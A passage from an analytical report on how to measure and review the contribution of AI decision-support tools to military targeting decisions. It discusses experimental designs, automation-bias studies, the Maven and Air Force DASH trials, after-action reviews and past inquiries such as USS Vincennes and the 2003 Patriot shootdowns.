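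The rise in wrongful strikes is also less certain than the overall gain. It comes from ten changed answers, eight for the worse and two for the better. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about one of every nine tests. Serious errors are usually rarer than minor ones, so measuring them takes a larger test.

These choices also affect proposed laws. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a bill by US Senator Elissa Slotkin that would require proof that AI-enabled systems for using force make errors no more often than trained human operators. If officials compared only the AI's 40 errors with the staff's 50, the system in the example would pass, although its advice led to more wrongful strikes. Just Security notes that the Senate proposals give little guidance on whether tests should measure technical performance, military effectiveness,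 legal compliance or protection of civilians.

### Recording a judgement before the advice

The worked example relies on staff answering before they see the AI's label. This design needs relatively few cases because it compares the same people on the same images. The decision record includes an analyst's first estimate to make this comparison possible.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. Each cadet identified an aircraft, received advice and could then revise the answer. In about one round in nine, chosen at random, the cadet received no advice and could not revise. The experiment therefore cannot show how many cadets would have changed their answers just by looking again. A better control would let some people reconsider without advice.

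Asking people for a first answer can change their behaviour. They may later defend that answer, or put little effort into it because they know help is coming. Either would distort the estimate of how they would perform without the system.

The design also does not measure the system's influence on what people look at. If an analyst noticed the truck only because of the yellow box, there is no earlier judgement to compare. The same applies to options that never appear on the screen. War on the Rocks (2026) warned that AI-enabled workflows can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. In the 200-case test, the command had already chosen which vehicles everyone would examine, so this effect could not appear.

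### Withholding the advice at random

An exercise can capture these wider effects because its directors know where the launchers are and can have the software hide its advice for a random half of the cases or shifts. The two halves then differ in difficulty, fatigue and everything else only by chance, so the difference in results estimates the AI's contribution. Withholding the whole system for a shift also shows whether analysts find fewer vehicles when nothing directs their attention.

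Random withholding needs many more cases than asking people twice. A command would need about 540 cases with advice and 540 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 75 to 82 per cent. It would need even more if only a few analysts judged them all, because one unusually good analyst could affect hundreds of answers.

In a real operation, withholding a warning that a building is a school would be hard to defend. An exercise avoids that problem but lacks some of the fear, deception and confusion of combat.

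The baseline may also shift between repeated tests. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that officers who habitually defer to AI can lose their own practical judgement. If they are right, a staff that once scored 150 without help might score 140 after several years with the software. If the staff still scored 164 with it, the AI's measured contribution would rise from 14 cases to 24, although the system was no better and the staff was worse. Commands can detect this by keeping the unaided scores from each exercise and comparing them over time.

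### Shadow mode

Shadow mode means running a system on live cases without showing its output to the people who decide. Hospitals often call this a "silent trial" and use it to test clinical AI before doctors rely on it. A model might estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while doctors work as usual and see no alerts. Researchers later compare the hidden alerts with the patients' diagnoses. They can discover, for instance, that blood test results arrive too late for the model to use, a problem that might not show up in a test on tidy historical records.

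A command could do the same by letting the system label vehicles in live video while analysts work without seeing the labels. If someone later established what the vehicles were, shadow mode would provide every number in the first table of the worked example: 150 correct answers from the staff, 160 from the AI, 35 chances for the AI to help and 25 for it to harm. It would not show how often the staff would have accepted the AI's advice, because they never saw it, so the AI's contribution could be anywhere from a loss of 25 cases to a gain of 35.

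Human action can also obscure whether a hidden prediction was right. If a doctor happens to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a useful alert looks like a false alarm. A strike can likewise destroy the evidence of what a vehicle was.

A command could combine the three designs by starting in shadow mode, then randomly withholding the AI's output in exercises, and later recording first judgements for a sample of live decisions.

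### Why field data mislead

Combat supplies plenty of data on AI-assisted decisions, but armed forces have more reason to inspect what they struck than what they left alone. Suppose a staff reviews 1,000 vehicles and strikes 100, of which 80 prove to be launchers. If the 900 vehicles left alone included 10 launchers, the staff found 80 of 90 launchers, or 89 per cent. If they included 200, it found only 80 of 280, or 29 per cent. The strike results would be the same in both cases. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when doctors are more likely to order a definitive test for patients who already look ill.

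Even the struck targets may be hard to identify. Inspectors might confirm 50 launchers and 10 other vehicles but be unable to identify 40 burnt wrecks. Counting only the confirmed cases gives a success rate of 83 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. *Beyond Targeting*, published by Georgetown's CSET, notes that commanders struggle to get accurate data on friendly and enemy forces and that combat data are scarce. It recommends that units share performance figures with data scientists and testing specialists. Those figures would be more useful if reviewers also checked a random sample of the vehicles that nobody struck.

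Operational outcomes depend on more than the software. Rocket fire may stop because the strikes worked, because the enemy ran out of rockets or because of a ceasefire. Airwars' finding on civilian harm in Somalia is hard to interpret for the same reason.

The 2026 war in Iran has produced large figures but little evidence of what AI contributed. Just Security cites a sworn declaration in which the Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven workflows, aided by a government version of the chatbot Grok, with deploying over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. This figure measures volume, but not how many of the targets were correct or how many of them US forces would have struck anyway over a longer period. The war's best-known error, the strike on a school in Minab, is not publicly attributed to AI. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven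 had performed in the war. Kraus calls the net effect of automated warfare on civilian deaths unclear, which seems right on the public evidence.

### Maven's early tests and the 20-person cell

In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Just Security. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30 per cent. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed and officials have since claimed that they match or outperform people.

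The two percentages also measure the accuracy of the analysts and the machine separately, not how much the machine adds. Out of 100 tanks, analysts at the reported rate would miss 16. If the machine recognised those tanks as often as it does others, it would find about 10 of them, and together they could find 94. If it recognised only tanks that the analysts also found, it would add nothing. The percentages are compatible with either result. They also leave out false alarms, which could waste the analysts' time or lead to wrongful strikes.

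The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one exercise. The corps matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell, which, according to the study, many people regard as the most efficient in US military history.

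A comparison across two decades cannot isolate what AI contributed. The newer cell also had direct access to commercial and military satellite data, and software that passed requests from analysts to commanders and firing units. Much of this could save labour without any image recognition. In a better test, the same corps would run the same exercise with the recognition models switched off and the rest of the platform still working. A further run without the platform would show what the whole system added.

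Probasco reports the comparison without an error rate for either cell. General Kurilla, who led the corps and championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Army leaders then hoped that units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on targets in an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time per decision, including any second check. An exercise could measure how many errors people catch at that pace, and the result would matter more than the staffing ratio.

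Other writers have since treated the claim as established. The summary of CSET's *Beyond Targeting* uses it as a benchmark for improvements AI might bring elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, describe the result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. That differs from a hundredfold cut in staff, since 20 people could do the work of 2,000 without doing it any faster.

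### The US Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments on AI tools for battle planning, as part of a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Planning is a different task from recognising tanks, and Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. That caution applies to successes too.

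DASH-1 came closest to measuring how much the AI sped up decisions. Staff officers tried the new tools in a wargame, and the Air Force reported that the officers made decisions seven times faster with them (Breaking Defense, *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*).

For DASH-2, Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that the algorithms generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all the plans would work. The U.S. Department of War said the software was as accurate as people. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

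Each vendor produced roughly 300 solutions per problem. The department mentioned one case in which 70 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 solutions would be invalid, and someone would have to find them. If checking each one took a minute, one person would need five hours per problem. Commanders need only one good plan, so a staff could check a few solutions and ignore the rest, but then most of the extra options would contribute nothing.

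In DASH-3, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain used tools from six companies and an Air Force team to work on problems such as planning long-range strikes and moving aircraft to new bases. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports a 97 per cent success rate for the best machine-generated plans, where success meant that a plan was viable and tactically valid. People using traditional methods took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. The machines were up to 90 per cent faster.

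Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several qualifications from an interview with Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work. The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, not the average one. The company behind that tool had carefully adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance in the briefing material so that the software could use them. The human planners faced deliberately unfamiliar problems under pressure, and most had trained mainly for air operations. One had two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48 per cent figure may therefore be a poor guide to how experienced staff would perform on familiar work.

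The headline figures also compare machines with people, whereas a decision support system is meant to help people. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The most useful comparison would be between the quality of plans that officers finished with the tools and the quality of plans that similar officers made without them.

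Planners would also need to know how much time the tools save overall. According to Breaking Defense, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing an executable plan. If the other 12 steps took three hours in total, cutting the time to generate courses of action from 19 minutes to one would shorten the whole process by only 9 per cent. Ohlund did not describe any of the six companies' tools as ready for operational use, though newer ones may be.

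Two smaller trials at US Army colleges gave more mixed results. Small Wars Journal described an experiment at the Command and General Staff College in which AI sped up text-heavy parts of mission analysis, but people still had to check that its output was realistic and make the final judgement. Military Strategy Magazine reported that language models in an Army War College trial were unreliable at calculation and geographical reasoning. AI test results, favourable or not, go out of date quickly. The strongest models now do research-level mathematics, so the finding about calculation may no longer hold.

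### Experiments on reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on how people use this kind of advice, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft from its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

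Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed their answers. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25 per cent among those with a little more and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. This fits a theory that a little knowledge leads people to trust AI before they know enough to recognise its limits.

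However, a switching rate does not show whether people switched for the better. In the 200-case example, the staff changed 34 answers, or 17 per cent. If 24 of the changes had been harmful and 10 helpful, the rate would have been the same, but the net gain of 14 cases would have become a loss of 14.

The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues used the same task and did count right and wrong answers. It compared 236 cadets surveyed in 2025 with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences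 such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, which is sensible. It is less clear whether military education explains their better results. The cadets volunteered, they answered three years later than the public, and they had done much better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is close to guessing. The adjustment for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

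The paper also reports that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", or rejection of correct AI advice, in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with advice. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include cases where the AI agreed with the cadet. About half of the 516 should have involved correct advice, yet the paper counts aversion in 229. Many of those cadets had probably been right from the start and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

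*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used a replica of a real targeting system to create a more realistic setting, and found that serving personnel were reluctant to rely on AI. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information removed the gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

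The result challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. It does not show that their caution improved their decisions, because willingness to strike does not measure whether a decision was correct. Rejecting a target prevented a wrongful strike if the system had made a mistake, but otherwise meant missing a valid target. The result also comes from comparing AI advice with human advice, so it does not show how the same people would have decided with neither.

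Short experiments may understate how much people rely on a system in daily use. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen hundreds of correct labels has less reason to check the next one than a cadet who has seen ten pieces of advice, about half of them wrong. As models improve, they will make fewer errors, but staff may catch a smaller share of them.

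Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The labels may have been obviously correct, or the officer may have stopped checking them. Inserting a few known errors during an exercise would help show whether an officer is still checking.

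## After-action reviews of AI-supported decisions

Planting known errors in an exercise can show that an officer has stopped checking the machine's labels, but not why. Military units usually look for the reason in an after-action review, a structured discussion held after an operation or exercise about what people intended, what happened, why it happened, and what to change.

### Origins and standard questions

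*Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) traces the after-action review partly to the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall. During the Second World War, Marshall found that official records had too little detail to reconstruct a battle, so he gathered the soldiers who had fought in it and questioned them as a group. Historians held more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone.

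In training exercises, umpires used to decide who had won by weighing factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. The senior umpire then lectured the unit on its mistakes. Soldiers resented these lectures, which rested largely on opinion. In 1973 the Army introduced a better scoring method, in which each soldier wore a numbered helmet and carried a rifle with a telescope. To "kill" an opponent, a soldier had to read the number on the helmet, fire a blank and report the number to a controller. In early trials of such methods, soldiers began meeting on their own to work out what had happened. Army researchers built the after-action review around that kind of discussion in the mid-1970s. Much of the scoring was later done with lasers and computer simulations.

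The U.S. Army's *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) divides every review, in training or in operations, into four parts. Participants go over what was supposed to happen, establish what happened, decide what was right or wrong with it, and work out how to do the task differently next time. They also name who is responsible for each change. A formal review for a battalion takes about two hours and needs a prepared site with maps or models. In an informal one, a squad can retrace a skirmish using pinecones. The Army has since issued a newer manual that also covers reviews in combat, announced in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025).

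The Army tells leaders to ask questions instead of lecturing, because soldiers remember more of what they discover for themselves. But Salter and Klein (2007), in *After Action Reviews*, observed 40 reviews at an Army training centre and found that even skilled facilitators often slipped into lecturing, sometimes because they felt obliged to get through every prepared slide. In an earlier study they cite, review leaders made 1,959 comments and asked 354 questions. A decision support system could make this worse, because its logs give leaders more material to put on slides.

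### Damage, civilian harm and discipline

Several other inquiries might follow the strike on the grocer's truck. In a battle damage assessment, staff judge what the strike did to its target. They would watch the vehicle burn at 14:18 and might well record a success. In a civilian harm assessment, investigators ask whether the strike killed or injured civilians or damaged their property, so they need to find out who was in or near the truck. A disciplinary inquiry would examine whether someone broke a rule and should be punished. It might focus on the colonel, who wrote "Launcher confirmed on video" without opening the video.

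The staff need the findings on damage and civilian harm at the after-action review, because otherwise they may go on believing that they hit a launcher. Passing the review's discussion to a disciplinary inquiry is riskier. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli note in their 2013 meta-analysis of debriefs that people who expect to be punished become more defensive and share less information. Their definition of a debrief excludes any meeting held mainly to judge performance.

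### Evidence from training and its limits for combat

A meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with a combined size of 2,136 and found that debriefs raised performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (*d* = 0.67). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team with a debrief would outperform about 75 per cent of teams without one. The abstract gives the improvement as about 25 per cent, which probably refers to this move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, and commanders should not take it to mean that debriefs would reduce wrongful strikes by 25 per cent.

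Muñoz (2022) reports that Keiser and Arthur's later meta-analysis found a larger effect, *d* = 0.79. That would put the average reviewed team ahead of about 79 per cent of unreviewed teams. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates the quality of this analysis as fairly low. Keiser and Arthur combined 61 studies without analysing how much the results varied, and their checks for publication bias, the tendency to publish only favourable results, produced mixed findings.

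The benefit may well extend beyond training, since Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found similar average effects in simulated and real settings. But a real setting could be an ordinary workplace, which is very different from a targeting cell under fire. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of Keiser and Arthur's findings for child welfare agencies, cautions that most of the rigorous studies took place in training.

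Combat also lacks the reliable account of who hit what that made after-action reviews work in exercises, where lasers and controllers supplied it. After a real strike, the staff may never learn what was in the truck they hit, and they can agree on a version of events that is wrong. Reviews are therefore likely to have the least effect for strikes that nobody can inspect afterwards. Teamwork is a more promising subject, because the people who know whether a major heard an analyst's objection are in the room.

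According to QIC-WD, objective records make reviews more effective because participants do not have to rely on memory alone. A decision record could serve the same purpose as a video of an exercise, but research on ordinary debriefs gives little guidance on how to use one. Keiser examined 91 studies for *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* and found that most treated technology as a side issue.

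### A review adapted to AI

The Army's four questions still apply when software has given advice, but "what happened" now includes what the software displayed and why. A unit could add five steps to the review.

An after-action review would begin by replaying the screens as each person saw them. The map software may since have replaced the satellite image with a newer one, so opening the same page today could mislead the reviewers. Suppose a replay of a truck strike shows that the analyst's screen had a warning that the image was over two hours old, but the colonel's summary page showed neither the warning nor a second analyst's objection. It would then be wrong to ask why the colonel ignored them, because they were not on that page.

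Next, the facilitator asks what each person believed before the advice appeared. Participants should write down their answers separately, before anyone of higher rank speaks, and then compare them with the decision record. The record includes the first analyst's estimate of 40 per cent, from 14:01. The colonel recorded no estimate, so the review has to rely on the colonel's memory, and the review report should note this.

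A technician then reruns the same version of the model with the same inputs and settings. If the vehicle detector again gives 87 per cent, the record probably contains everything that mattered. If it gives 52 per cent, something in the record is missing or wrong, and the unit needs to find it before drawing other conclusions. A language model's output often depends partly on chance, so a single rerun proves little. If a model recommends a strike in 14 of 20 reruns and waiting in the other six, the staff might have received different advice if they had asked again.

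Once the rerun matches the original, the technician changes one input at a time. The results below are invented. As before, the system shows a label only above 80 per cent.

| Rerun | Launcher score | Label shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 87 per cent | Yes |
| Query changed to "What is parked near the warehouse road?" | 87 per cent | Yes |
| Warehouse's shadow removed from the image | 84 per cent | Yes |
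| Satellite image from 13:55 in place of the one from 11:41 | 31 per cent | No |

The label disappears only with the newer image. That could mean the model scored the same truck very differently in two pictures, which would be a fault in the model. It could also mean that a real launcher stood there at 11:41 and left before the grocer parked. An analyst has to compare the two images to tell which happened. If they show different vehicles, the model was right about the picture it received, and retraining it would not prevent a similar mistake.

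Changing one input at a time can miss causes that have an effect only in combination. The reruns also show only what changed the model's output. Finding out what would have changed the colonel's mind requires the experiments used to measure an AI system's contribution.

Some existing software would suit this kind of test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches for schools, hospitals and other civilian sites within a set distance of a proposed target. The user chooses the distance, the lists to search and the number of checks. If a rerun at 300 metres finds a school that the original check at 200 metres missed, the unit should look at who chose the shorter distance. If the school does not appear at any distance, the list is probably incomplete or out of date.

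Finally, the participants assign each cause to the data, the model, the interface, the staff or the command. In the truck case, if the two images do show different vehicles, the participants might reach these findings.

| Source of the problem | Finding | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The newest satellite image in the system was over two hours old | Require a recent image for any target that can drive away |
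| Model | No fault found; a launcher was there at 11:41 | None |
| Interface | The colonel's page omitted the age warning and the objection | Show both next to the approval button |
| Staff | The colonel approved the strike without opening the video | Require the approving officer to watch it |
| Command | Orders allowed validation while an objection was unanswered | Require a written answer first |

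One event can have causes in several rows, and those causes can affect one another. The colonel may have skipped the video because the command expected a decision every few minutes. A unit that listed only "human error" would retrain the colonel and leave the next officer with the same summary page and deadline. The Army's guide also requires a named person to carry out each change. A sergeant can change a checklist, but changing the summary page may require the supplier.

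The unit will also need someone who understands the software. Probasco and colleagues recommend that units appoint an AI safety officer, like the officers who already handle weapons safety, to advise operators and document incidents. An officer who collected the findings from many reviews could notice, for instance, that outdated images contributed to 9 of the last 40 errors.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

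Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was easier to predict than it was. Once everyone at the review knows that the targeted truck belonged to a grocer, the crates seem obvious in the video, and the analyst may sincerely remember having more doubts than are in the record. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. It can make a careful decision look reckless after civilians die. It can also hide carelessness, because if a colonel approves a strike without watching the video and the vehicle turns out to be a launcher, the unit may see nothing to discuss.

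Hiding the result from reviewers limits both. Officers from another unit could receive the decision record up to 14:09, with nothing about the strike or the patrol's report, and judge whether approval was reasonable. The organisers should mix in records of successful strikes and rejected targets, because otherwise the reviewers will guess that every decision they are given went badly.

A command can also measure how much knowing the outcome sways its reviewers. Suppose ten officers read the record without the outcome, and seven consider the approval reasonable. Ten similar officers read the same record plus the patrol's report of what happened, and only two consider it reasonable. Both groups judged the same decision, so the gap must come from knowing the outcome or from chance differences between the officers. A gap this large would be unusual by chance, though a larger test would give stronger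 evidence.

Reviewers still need to learn the outcome, because nobody would have thought to look for the 13:55 image without knowing that the target was a grocer's truck. The review can therefore have two stages. Reviewers first record their judgement of the decision without knowing the outcome, then use the outcome to look for causes. Where they can, they should choose in advance which reruns of the model to do. A technician who knows the right answer can keep altering inputs until the model gives it, and then mistake the last alteration for the cause.

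Blind review has practical limits. The people who took part in the strike already know how it ended, and if it made the news, many outsiders do too. Outsiders who do not know the outcome may misunderstand the local situation. Their verdict works best as a check on the unit's own review.

### The scale of the 2026 Iran campaign

A unit that carries out two strikes a week can fully review each one. But in the 2026 war in Iran, Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli strikes over 40 days, an average of 425 a day, according to Just Security. The two governments' figures add up to about the same total. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 US targets in 38 days, and The Jerusalem Post (2026) put the Israeli total at around 4,000.

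The pace of strikes was much faster at the start of the campaign than on average. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) estimated that the two forces hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours. The US-led coalition against Islamic State had needed six months to hit just over 3,000. After the first day, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Small Wars Journal. US forces averaged 273 a day in the last two weeks, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). Israel reported a comparable rate in Gaza in 2023, with 11,000 targets in 23 days, or about 478 a day.

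None of these figures is a count of decisions. Airwars stresses that targets, strikes and munitions are separate measures with no standard ratio between them. The roughly 4,000 Israeli targets had about 6,700 components and involved around 10,800 attacks, because a single target could be an entire base. *Between Missiles and Repression* (2026), a report by the human rights group HRANA, documented 12,798 attacks in 6,324 incidents and does not claim to be complete. A command that wants to sample its decisions must first define what counts as one, such as one officer's approval of one strike. The calculations below assume one decision for each of the 17,000 targets.

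If five people spent an hour reviewing each decision, the reviews would take 85,000 working hours, or more than a year's work for 40 people. Reviewing a random sample of 300 decisions would take 1,500 hours, which a large headquarters could manage. Just Security reports that the US government has significantly cut the resources for such reviews.

### What a clean sample of 300 proves

Suppose the reviewers find no flaw in any of the 300 decisions. If a share *p* of all decisions is flawed, the chance that *n* decisions picked at random are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a flaw rate of 1 per cent and a sample of 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. If the true rate were 1 per cent or higher, a sample of this size would contain no flawed decisions less than one time in 20. The reviewers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

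When a random sample of *n* cases contains no flaws, the upper limit on the flaw rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A clean sample of 30 gives a limit of about 10 per cent, and one of 3,000 gives about 0.1 per cent.

Even if the reviewers find no flaws in the sample, that result is compatible with about 170 flawed decisions among the 17,000, or 1 per cent. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the reviewers cannot establish that from the sample. If they find three flaws, their best estimate is 1 per cent, or 170 decisions, and the upper limit rises to about 2.6 per cent, or some 440 decisions.

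The limit of 1 per cent also assumes that reviewers recognise every flaw in the sample. If they catch only half, the true rate could be as high as about 2 per cent, or 340 decisions, even when they find no flaws. A command can estimate the catch rate by slipping records with known flaws into the sample.

The flaw rate on a single day can also be much higher than the overall rate. If 1,000 of the 17,000 decisions came in the first 24 hours, a random sample of 300 would include only about 18 of them. Even if reviewers found no flaws in those 18, the flaw rate that day could still be around 15 per cent, or about 150 flawed decisions. Staff were probably busiest then, so it makes sense to review extra cases from the opening hours and report them separately. American and Israeli decisions also need separate samples, because the two forces have their own staffs and rules.

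### Uneventful cases and rejected advice

Units naturally review the strikes that went wrong, which helps them find possible causes. To tell whether those causes matter, they also need to review strikes that nobody complained about. Suppose 12 of 20 harmful strikes relied on an image more than two hours old. If only 10 per cent of the strikes without complaints did, old images are a likely cause. If 60 per cent did, the harmful strikes were no different in this respect, and the unit should look for other causes.

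Some strikes are uneventful only by luck. Suppose staff approve ten targets without checking the age of the image, and nine of the vehicles happen not to have moved. A review of only the strike that went wrong would find one lapse when there were ten. Reviewing the other nine would let staff learn from lapses that did no harm, and people may discuss those more openly.

Rejected recommendations also belong in the sample. When an analyst correctly overrules a launcher label, the unit can learn what gave the mistake away and teach it to others. It can also find out what misled an analyst who overruled a correct label. Reviewers should also look at any staff that never rejects a recommendation.

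Air & Space Forces Magazine describes another Palantir application in which AI flags possible civilians near a target, and users confirm or reject each detection. Wrongly rejecting a detection removes a warning that someone might be killed, so rejections in this application should make up a larger share of the review sample than their number alone would justify. Reviewers should also check some places where the software flagged nothing, because there is no rejection to review when it misses civilians.

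### Published reviews

Public accounts of military AI tend to describe tests. In June 2025, for example, the US Air Force's 805th Combat Training Squadron tested an AI tool that gives targeting teams recommendations in real time. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the aim was to reduce mental workload and speed up parts of the targeting process, but it did not report any errors, their causes or resulting changes. The interviews about the Air Force's DASH-3 planning experiment come closer to a review, because participants explained where the tools fell short and why the human planners had struggled.

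Units may review their AI systems thoroughly but keep the reviews secret, often for good reason. Probasco and colleagues still urge armed forces to consider publishing at least some incident reports, which could help other militaries and civilian users avoid the same harm. Congress may not require publication. According to Just Security, none of the Senate's 2026 bills on military AI addresses post-strike reviews of civilian harm to which AI contributed.

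## Three investigations of machine-aided decisions

Armed forces seldom publish reviews of routine strikes, but when a machine-aided decision kills the wrong people, a government may have to hold an inquiry and publish part of it. The US Navy did so after one of its cruisers shot down an airliner in 1988, and American and British authorities did so after Patriot missiles destroyed friendly aircraft in 2003. The Pentagon has also investigated the February 2026 bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, the only one of the three cases that involves modern AI, but it appears not to have released its findings.

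### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

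The ship's Aegis combat system collected radar tracks and the identifying codes that aircraft transponders transmit, displayed them to the crew, and recorded them on tape. It used no machine learning. Aegis can fire automatically in some modes, but that day it served as decision support, because Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. For the Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

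| | Ship's tapes | Crew's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Height when the ship fired | About 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder code | Civilian | Military, of a kind linked to F-14s |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had pointed the ship's transponder reader at the airliner while it was near the runway and had not moved the reader as the airliner flew away. The reader then picked up a signal from a military aircraft at the airport.

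Fogarty's team attributed the imagined descent to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which, after one operator reported a military code, others unconsciously fitted later readings to the attack they expected. Some later analysts also blame a change of track number. Aegis had given the airliner a new number, and the old one went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen the American aircraft's altitude. If that happened, the system's design contributed more to the error than the official explanation implies.

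The frigate USS Sides had independently tracked the same aircraft, and its data also showed a steady climb. Without the tapes and the data from Sides, investigators would have had little evidence to contradict the several crew members who sincerely remembered a descent. But the tapes could not show what each person had believed, so investigators relied on interviews held after everyone knew that the target had been an airliner.

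The investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Its data were accurate, but the design made it hard to see that the aircraft was climbing. The large screens showed an aircraft's position and heading but not its altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. Fogarty recommended changing the displays. In the terms of an after-action review, the causes lay mainly with the staff and the interface.

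The tapes show that the belief about the airliner's altitude was false, but nobody can be sure that Rogers would have held fire if he had known the correct altitude. He had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The aircraft was coming closer and had not answered radio warnings, many of them on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq

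The Patriot air defence system had the opposite problem in 2003. Its computer gave its crews wrong information. On 23 March a US battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

Patriot's computer classifies each radar track as an aircraft or as a type of missile. It classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew checked for a friendly transponder signal, received none and fired in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, concluded that the crew had followed the rules then in force.

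The board traced the false classification to criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which was too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor view of what else was in the air. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two kinds of transponder check. The Tornado should still have answered the other check. The board thought the most likely reason it did not was a power failure in its transponder, but could not prove this.

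The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once the aircraft changed course. This estimate was possible because the classification rules were explicit and investigators could apply them to a slightly later flight path.

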